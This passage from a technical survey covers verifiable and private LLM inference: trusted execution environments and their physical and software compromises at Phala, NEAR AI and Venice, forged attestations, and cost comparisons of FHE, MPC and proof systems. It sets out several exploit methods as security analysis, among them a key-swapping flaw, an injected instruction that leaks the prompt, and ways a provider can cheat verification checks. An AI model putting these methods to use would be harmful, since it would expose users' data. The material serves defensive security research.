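AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a reply to TEE.fail, states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Breckenridge and colleagues note that the manufacturers' threat models exclude such attacks in general. Breckenridge and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their own threat model, assuming that their system runs somewhere like a reputable cloud provider's data center.

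This reply is reasonable when the threat is an intruder on the network. The attackers Dragos found inside three providers worked remotely, so an interposer would have been no use to them. The reply is also fairly convincing when a small AI company rents its servers from a large cloud operator. The AI company can't open the servers, and the operator would be risking its whole business if it read one customer's prompts.

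It fails when the provider owns the machine, because the TEE is supposed to keep the provider out. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, makes this point about all three 2025 attacks. Some sellers in the Dragos study ran models on computers at home, where nobody would notice an interposer. Providers can also have a large incentive to cheat. Secretly quantizing a 70-billion-weight model saves about $26,000 a year on each copy, more than 160 times the cost of DDRop's parts.

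Even an honest data center can't rule out physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and authorities who compel the operator to give them access.

### Phala and NEAR AI

Phala and NEAR AI both sell inference in TEEs, and neither of their November 2026 incidents required a flaw in the chips. According to Miller, the intruder at Phala got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. Miller argues that a properly used TEE would have stopped the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that production traffic was passing through Phala software in such a mode.

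A client that requires a valid attestation with an approved measurement should refuse such a server. But most of Phala's traffic came from OpenRouter, whose customers send prompts to OpenRouter instead of connecting directly to the TEE. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after November 11. Miller reports that Phala was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter removed, although TEE providers handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Three cases are too few to show that TEE providers are less secure than others.

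The systems around Phala's TEEs had already caused trouble. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud interface around June 1 to change other people's protected virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug and reversed the changes.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack through a flaw in software inside the TEE. An intruder exploited SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models, to execute code on one inference server. On November 8 the intruder could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users, and chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE.

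Miller traces the break-in to two mistakes. NEAR AI had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, one of which could run code sent to it, and a bug in NEAR AI's proxy let outside requests reach them. The app maker teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. It pointed out the missing password in August and noted in September that only the proxy blocked attackers, but it missed the proxy bug and the function that could run code.

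Attestation could not have warned customers, because the hardware measures a program only when it loads. SGLang was the approved program, so its measurement would still have matched while the intruder's code was running. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers, reported it to the SGLang project and replaced its credentials.

### The encryption flaw at Venice

Venice resells inference from TEE providers and offers end-to-end encryption, which should prevent its own servers from reading the conversation. The client encrypts the prompt for the TEE and sends a key for encrypting the reply. But the reply key is outside the encrypted part, and Venice's server rewrites that field on every request. An insider or intruder at Venice could insert a different key and read the reply, according to a report by the researcher KTibow that Miller describes. KTibow also pointed out that Venice or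 Phala could expose the prompt by adding an instruction to repeat the whole conversation.

The report describes what an insider could do, but does not document a known theft. If the client put the reply key inside the encrypted part, nobody along the route could replace it. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

Juraj Bednar wrote a program that encrypts prompts for Venice on the user's own machine. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026), he reports that Phala's TEE, which first decrypts the prompt, used a development version of its system software. The TEE also built its program at startup, partly from stored files, instead of running a fixed program whose hash the hardware had recorded. A client could therefore verify the attestation without learning exactly which code would read the prompt.

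### Nine recurring failures

These cases fit a wider pattern. For *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Daniel Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based inference systems and identified nine recurring classes of failure. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, gives three examples in which a client's checks could succeed although the provider had not performed the computation the client approved:

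- The model running in the TEE was not the one the client had approved.
- The client's checks did not cover the generation settings, such as the temperature.
- Nothing showed that the attested processor and the attested GPU had taken part in the same inference.

The third failure would let a provider combine a genuine attestation from one GPU with work done on another, unprotected one.

### Forged attestations and the manufacturer

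A forger with a stolen attestation key can pass off an ordinary computer as a TEE that runs the approved code. Every check the client makes succeeds, so it encrypts its prompt with the forger's public key. The forger can then read the prompt and answer with any model, and the client loses both privacy and correctness.

A key stolen from one chip is useful until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key's certificate. A manufacturer that was dishonest, or acting under a secret court order, would be a much greater threat, because it could certify a key that belongs to no chip or sell chips with a hidden way into the TEE. The client could not tell, because the certificate would be genuine. There is no public evidence that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has done either, but few outsiders could detect a deliberate flaw in a chip with billions of transistors.

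Apple reduces this risk for its machines in Google's data centers by requiring attestations that rest on two independent manufacturers. If each manufacturer independently had a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.01 percent. But protections from different manufacturers can depend on each other. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the keys exposed by TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD processors, also undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs.

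A forged attestation can also cause harm long after the attack. Breckenridge and colleagues' system issues certificates about a person's records, and a certificate from a compromised TEE stays valid even if the compromise lasted only a moment. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the usual remedy for a similar kind of certificate. The manufacturer revokes the vulnerable firmware version, every certificate issued under it then fails verification, and the issuer has to repeat the computation on a repaired machine.

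### Proving where the machine is

One response to physical attacks is to give the client evidence of where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this data center execution assurance, meaning a statement that a TEE is running inside a cloud provider's physically protected building, "and not in somebody's side-channel lab". Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, notes that some cloud providers already supply part of this evidence. Microsoft's attestation service checks a TEE's evidence and issues a signed token, and Google signs certificates for the security modules of its virtual machines.

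These signatures can exclude a seller who keeps a server at home, but the client then has to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip's manufacturer. Microsoft's checking service is also closed, so outsiders can't examine how it does its checks.

Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machine, because anyone with a reason to cheat shouldn't have physical access to it. A large cloud operator can do this for a small AI company. A company that runs its own models in its own data centers has no neutral host, so its customers still depend on its internal controls.

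### Opening the code to auditors

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a WhatsApp feature that processes users' encrypted messages in TEEs, for example to summarize them. Before the launch, the auditors found several flaws that compromised the feature's privacy. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, patched them all. The auditors warn that any input the hardware doesn't measure, and any missing check, can become a vulnerability.

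A company that wants to keep its code secret can use Imamura's method instead. A public auditing program runs inside a TEE, examines the secret source code and signs the result together with the code's hash. A second program, also in a TEE, compiles the code and signs a statement linking the same hash to the measurement of the compiled program. The client checks that this measurement matches the one in the provider's attestation. The client then knows, without seeing the code, which tests the running program passed.

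The verdict is only as informative as the tests. Imamura's prototype checked the syntax of Python scripts and scanned them for common security mistakes, which is much easier than auditing an inference server. A company could also run many audits and publish only the favorable ones, so clients should specify in advance which tests they require. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies a similar idea to models, running safety benchmarks inside a TEE and publishing attested results.

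### Proofs about the enclosed software

Audits and tests can miss mistakes, as the reviews of NEAR AI and Venice did. In December 2026 Kang presented Confine, which uses formal proofs to rule out certain behavior in every execution that the proof's model covers. These proofs are about the program itself, so unlike SNARKs, they don't have to be generated again for each answer.

Verity, one of Confine's two parts, is an inference service designed for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B. The proofs establish that a successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it goes back through the requesting client's encrypted channel. This matters because an inference program reuses memory. If it read attention keys and values left over from Alice's medical question while answering Bob, it could reveal her data to him without breaking ordinary memory-safety rules.

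Bastion, developed with the company Intrinsic Technologies, proves a narrower property about the compiled form of an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying the program. The proof shows that the program can't create, change or delete files and can send output only through one designated private channel, so it can't keep a hidden log of prompts on disk. The proof holds for any weights in the Llama-2-7B layout, so the provider can replace the weights without a new proof.

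A similar proof for a complete inference server could have ruled out the kind of flaw that the intruder used at NEAR AI. It would not have helped at Phala, where the server ran without its protection, and it can't help a client who accepts a forged attestation. The verified programs are also far simpler than commercial ones. Verity's model has 0.6 billion weights, and llama2.c is a teaching program of about 1,000 lines that handles one conversation at a time on an ordinary processor. SGLang serves many customers at once on GPUs and has many times more code.

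## The designs compared and combined

Trusted hardware is the only design that protects the answer, the prompt and the weights at close to ordinary speed, but one stolen key can undo all of that protection. Every other design lacks a guarantee or runs far more slowly. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for SIGMA, a two-server multiparty protocol, and puts the usual overhead of a TEE at 5 to 10 percent, above the 1 percent that Hazy Research measured.

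| Design | Soundness | Input privacy | Weight privacy | Who must be trusted | Overhead | Delay | Largest model shown (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed reruns | exact | no | no | one honest provider | 2–4 | one more run | 8 billion |
| Fingerprints (TOPLOC, DiFR) | statistical | no | no | a verifier who has the weights | about 1, plus the verifier's pass | under a second | 30 billion |
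| Maverick, checks only | error below 1 in 10¹⁸ per product | no | no | nobody | about 1, plus network traffic | 7–33 tokens per second | 400 billion |
| Maverick, checks and masks | same | yes | no | a client machine close to the provider | about 1 | 257 exchanges per token | 72 billion |
| Sable | error of 1 in 2¹⁰³ per attempt | no | no | nobody | 41–50 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 32 billion |
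| FlashProve | negligible error, for one token by default | no | yes | nobody | 72–94 | about 1 min for 1,024 tokens | 400 billion |
| FlashProve-Next | exposes replies that are at least half wrong | no | yes, in design | nobody | not known for large models | 450 s | 0.6 billion |
| FHE | none | yes | not a stated goal | the provider, for correctness | about 20,000 | 97 s per token | 8 billion |
| MPC | none in the fastest systems | yes | in some protocols | servers that don't collude | about 5,000–30,000 | 22 s to 5 min per token | 7 billion |
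| TEE | yes, if the chip and code are sound | yes | yes | manufacturer, code reviewers, whoever can touch the machine | 1.01–1.1 | almost none | 32 billion |

"Nobody" means that the client relies only on mathematics and on its own computer.

### The price of one request

The common example, taken from Solberg's measurements, is a prompt of about 4,080 tokens and a 16-token reply from Qwen2.5-32B. A widely used inference program running an 8-bit version of the model took about 1.1 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, which costs 0.074 cents at $2.50 an hour for the chip. The table's costs are based on $3 an hour for every other type of chip.

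| Design | Cost | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.074 cents | 1.1 s | measured |
| TEE | 0.074–0.081 cents | 1.1–1.2 s | scaled: adds 1 to 10 percent |
| Fingerprint | 0.11 cents | 1.5 s | scaled: adds one measured pass for the verifier |
| Two runs of the integer model | 0.26 cents | 1.9 s | measured run, doubled |
| Maverick with masks, inside a data center | 0.36–0.54 cents | 2–3 s | scaled from a 72-billion-weight model; leaves out preparing the masks |
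| FlashProve | 6.2 cents | 30 min | scaled from Llama 4 Maverick in batches of 24 |
| Sable | 6.6 cents | 94 s | measured |
| Maverick, checks only, over the internet | 57 cents | 7.5 min | scaled from the data sent per token, at one cent per gigabyte |
| FHE | $15 | 5 hours | scaled from Llama-3-8B |
| Two-server MPC | $89 | 15 hours | scaled from Llama-2-7B |

The FHE figure starts from TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds for 128 tokens. Scaling this to a prompt 32 times as long and a model four times as large gives 3.4 hours. Another 15 tokens, at four times Cachemir's estimate of 97 seconds per token, add 1.6 hours, for a total of 5 hours. With Themis, reading the prompt alone would take 13 hours. You et al. measured speedups of 3.7 to 6.3 on eight chips, depending on the implementation, so eight chips would shorten the 5 hours to between 50 and 80 minutes but raise the cost.

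SIGMA took 22.1 seconds for one pass over 131 tokens, which would take an unprotected chip about 9 milliseconds. In Pal and colleagues' test, each further token of the reply took about as long as the whole prompt, which is why 16 tokens are so expensive. A protocol that stored the keys and values of earlier tokens could bring the cost closer to that of a single pass, about $5.60. Both encrypted estimates are probably too low, because the computation for attention grows faster than the length of the text.

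Maverick needs the least computation of any cryptographic design, but it has to send 57 gigabytes over the internet for this request. Running it on two machines in the same data center avoids that internet traffic.

Using Sable to prove four such requests together lowers the proof's cost from 6.4 to 4.4 cents per request. Solberg warns against mixing different clients' requests this way, because the verifier of a batch sees all the prompts in it. Choosing a model that uses few of its weights per token helps less than one might expect. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, yet its proof still took 84.7 seconds.

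The FlashProve figure is hypothetical because the request is longer than the system accepts. FlashProve-Next is missing from the table because the work it requires depends on the number and size of the samples, so multiplying by the number of weights would be misleading.

### How the designs fail

If someone finds a fast way in 2040 to solve the mathematical problem that FHE's security relies on, a provider that stored encrypted prompts from 2026 could read all of them, and the clients would never know. A medical record can still be sensitive after 14 years. Maverick's masks carry the same risk because their security relies on a related assumption. Secret shares and truly random one-time masks avoid it because they hide the data however much computing power an attacker has.

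A provider who could find collisions in the hash function could forge proofs that verifiers would accept. But this flaw would not make any prompt readable, and proofs made before anyone knew of it would still be good evidence.

Colluding servers can also expose old data if they kept their shares. They leave no trace, and the leak can't be undone. In refereed delegation, collusion produces a wrong answer, which someone may discover later. If the client keeps the prompt, the reply and the commitment to an open model, an honest party can rerun the job years afterward.

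Clients can't notice a stolen attestation key either, but the thief can't use it to decrypt earlier traffic, because clients encrypted their prompts with other keys that the TEE generated. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory is more dangerous. If the TEE uses the same connection key for months, that attacker can also decrypt any traffic recorded in that time, so the program should replace its keys often.

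Sampling exposes no additional data when it fails, but a provider that derives the samples from its own commitment can retry until they miss an error. In FlashProve-Next, 105 random samples all miss an error that affects 10 percent of the work about once in 64,000 attempts, and nobody else sees the failed attempts. Retrying is harder if an outsider supplies the random seed after the provider has committed. Song's version of this allows for 2³⁰ attempts instead of 2⁶⁴ and needs 153 samples in total instead of 315, though its guarantee is also weaker.

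The most profitable substitution is well above the threshold. When Song quantized every matrix product, 68 percent of the computation counted as wrong, and all of it did under a stricter rule that also takes a block's recent inputs into account.

### Proofs over encrypted computation

FHE without a check can lose privacy as well as correctness. In the toy encryption scheme, the secret key s was 321, and the client rounded b + a·s to the nearest hundred. The encrypted 3 gave 302. A provider who suspects that s is near 300 can add 1 to a and subtract 300 from b. The client then gets 302 + 321 − 300 = 323, which still rounds to 3, and doesn't complain. If the provider had guessed 700, the client would have got −77 and a nonsensical answer. Whether the client complains helps the provider narrow down the key. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*,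 report that practical attacks of this type exist against all major FHE schemes.

They compare three ways to make the provider prove that it ran the right computation:

- The client can attach secret tags to its data that remain valid only under the agreed operations. Only the client can make the tags, so they can't cover weights that the provider supplies. Merbaum and colleagues note that researchers have since broken the main encodings of VERITAS, a system of this type.
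- The provider can add a succinct proof, which can cover its secret weights. But FHE relies on rounding and on polynomials with very large coefficients, and both are awkward to express in a proof system's arithmetic.
- The provider can run the encrypted computation inside a TEE, which attests to the program. An attacker who reads the TEE's memory finds only encrypted data. One who forges the attestation can return wrong answers and try to recover the key as before.

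If proving encrypted arithmetic were as efficient as Sable is for ordinary inference, the $15 request would cost more than $600 and take over eight days on one chip. This estimate is optimistic because the two kinds of arithmetic fit together poorly.

### Proofs added to multiparty computation

*Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023) identifies 37 schemes that add verifiability to some form of private computation. It does not rank them by speed, because the schemes and their tests differ too much for a fair comparison.

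Some multiparty protocols detect cheating without a proof. *ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025) describes a system for database queries that can run on four servers, one of which may be malicious. If the honest servers detect a deviation, they stop, so a single malicious server can block every query. The client also pays for four servers instead of the two or three that ORQ needs against honest-but-curious ones.

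Such a protocol convinces only people who trust that most of the servers are honest. A proof can also convince outsiders, such as voters checking an election, and it remains sound even if all the servers collude, although the data is then no longer private. The servers have to build the proof from their shares because no server may see all the values. Each does at least as much work as an ordinary prover, so with two servers a proof like Sable's would add at least 13 cents to the priced request, which is little compared with the $89 for the computation itself.

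### Using privacy to make checking cheap

Pal and colleagues proposed two protocols in February 2026 for clients who already use private inference with an open model. In the simpler one, the client mixes three extra tokens into the prompt at random positions. These tokens come from a public list of short sequences for which a trusted party has computed the model's correct scores. An attention mask keeps them from affecting the real prompt. The provider can't read the data, so it doesn't know which tokens are extra. The client compares their scores with the listed ones. With a 128-token prompt, this adds about 2 percent to the work.

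The comparison is very sensitive to changes in the model. The differences between the scores totaled at most 10.9 in honest runs, at least 471 after one more step of training, and at least 3,499 after 8-bit quantization. These tests used models with at most 8 billion weights.

The provider can still cheat by running the right model on only some of the tokens. If it skips a random tenth of the positions, it still computes all three extra tokens 73 percent of the time. Over a 16-token reply with new positions for every pass, its chance of escaping detection falls to 0.6 percent. A one-token answer, however, gives the client only one chance to catch it. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using this protocol alone with MPC, where the servers can tell the token positions apart.

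Their other protocol marks every token. The client picks one of 100 noise patterns and blends it into the prompt's vectors, and a small trained program tries to recognize the pattern in each token's output. A provider who skips a token should have only a 1 percent chance of producing the right pattern. But the program identifies the pattern correctly only about 99 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, 72 percent of honest runs with 128 tokens would contain at least one mismatch, so the client has to tolerate a few mismatches.

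The protocol worked best with the same pattern on every token, but this may also create a more serious problem. A provider could apparently skip a token and copy another token's encrypted output into its place, and the program would find the expected pattern there. Pal and colleagues consider using the same pattern harmless.

Neither protocol works if all the servers collude, because they can then find the extra tokens. With a TEE, the extra tokens can expose a forged attestation only if the attacker can't read the prompt.

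For one pass of Llama-2-7B, SIGMA with these checks took 22.1 seconds, while zkLLM took 369.7 seconds to prove the same pass without hiding the prompt from the provider. Newer proof systems are faster than SIGMA for clients who want only correctness. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a much larger model in 92.5 seconds, while a single SIGMA pass over them would take 56 minutes by the scaling used above. The protocols remain useful to clients who also want privacy.

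### A hospital that sends records

A hospital mainly wants nobody else to read its records. If an open model with about 30 billion weights is good enough, the hospital should run it locally. At 4 bits per weight, the model fits easily on the $6,950 DGX Spark. Over three years, the machine costs about $7 a day, including electricity. Sending a single 4,000-token record under FHE would cost twice the machine's daily cost.

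If the hospital needs a proprietary model, a TEE in a neutral cloud operator's data center is the practical choice. The hospital's own software should check the attestation and encrypt each record directly for the TEE. The hospital still depends on the chip's manufacturer, so for records that must stay secret for decades, it may prefer to remove the names or not send those records at all.

MPC would give the hospital more control, because the hospital could run one of the servers itself, and the other servers could not reconstruct the records without it. But at 15 hours per request, MPC is too slow for care and too expensive for research on many records.

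### A buyer of cheap tokens

Someone who buys tokens at $1 per million pays 0.41 cents for 4,096 of them. A Sable proof for every request would cost 16 times as much as the tokens. If the provider offers a TEE whose measurement covers the weights, the buyer can rule out a secretly substituted model for an extra 1 to 10 percent, as long as the hardware's security isn't broken.

Without a TEE, random audits make more sense. Checking one reply in 1,000 with Token-DiFR adds almost nothing to the price. However, the contract has to specify the precision, the software and the type of chip, and let the buyer impose a fine.

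A proof is more useful when the two sides disagree. If the provider serves the integer model, the buyer can demand a Sable proof for the same one reply in 1,000. This raises the average price by 1.6 percent and gives the buyer evidence that a court or a marketplace can check without running the model. None of these checks stops the provider from reading the prompts.

### An auditor who may not see the weights

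AI developers and governments may want to show one another that they are respecting limits on dangerous work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that competition makes slowing down alone unattractive, so there could be strong demand for credible evidence that others are slowing down too.

Song explains why the cheaper checks don't suit a closed provider. Fingerprints and reruns require the weights, and a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. GPU attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. In a treaty between rival states, a chip's manufacturer may also be subject to one side's laws, and the other side may be able to extract a key.

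Zero-knowledge proofs avoid these problems, and FlashProve has shown that they can work for a model with 400 billion weights. But Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof with hidden weights establishes only that an answer came from the committed weights, not that those weights belong to a known reference model or that a certain amount of computation was spent. The auditor therefore has to connect the commitment to something it knows, for example by requiring proofs, under the same commitment, of the model's answers on a safety test.

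Even then, the proofs cover only the answers that the developer submits. They don't rule out other models running on other machines, so a treaty partner would also need a way to account for the chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. It rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are expert judgments, not test results, but they are consistent with the weaknesses of TEEs and proofs described here.

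### Limits that all the designs share

Every design reveals roughly how much the client asked and when. Fan and colleagues treat the length of the prompt and the running time as public. A client can hide the length by padding. In ORQ, for example, a search through a table of n records always returns n rows, so the servers can't tell how many matched. For a chatbot whose replies average 200 tokens, padding every reply to 500 would multiply the work of generating them by 2.5.

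A provider can also refuse to answer. Encryption prevents it from refusing requests because of their content, but it can still refuse them because of who sent them. An honest provider may sometimes have to refuse too. For example, Sable's integer model is undefined for inputs that push a value out of its range, and Solberg notes that if the weights are open, the client can check whether this really happened. Protection against refusals requires other providers who can do the same job. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, observe that blockchains provide this protection by having many machines run the same program, but do not keep the data confidential by default. Running a program on ten machines also costs ten times as much as running it on one.

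Finally, a correct computation can still give a bad answer, because the model can be wrong or its input false. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, if a model's input is a set of blood test results, cryptography can't show whether the laboratory mixed up the samples.

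Privacy can also make harmful use harder to detect. A TEE can run a misuse filter next to the model and report the filter's results. Under FHE, the filter would have to run on encrypted data, and only the client could decrypt its output.
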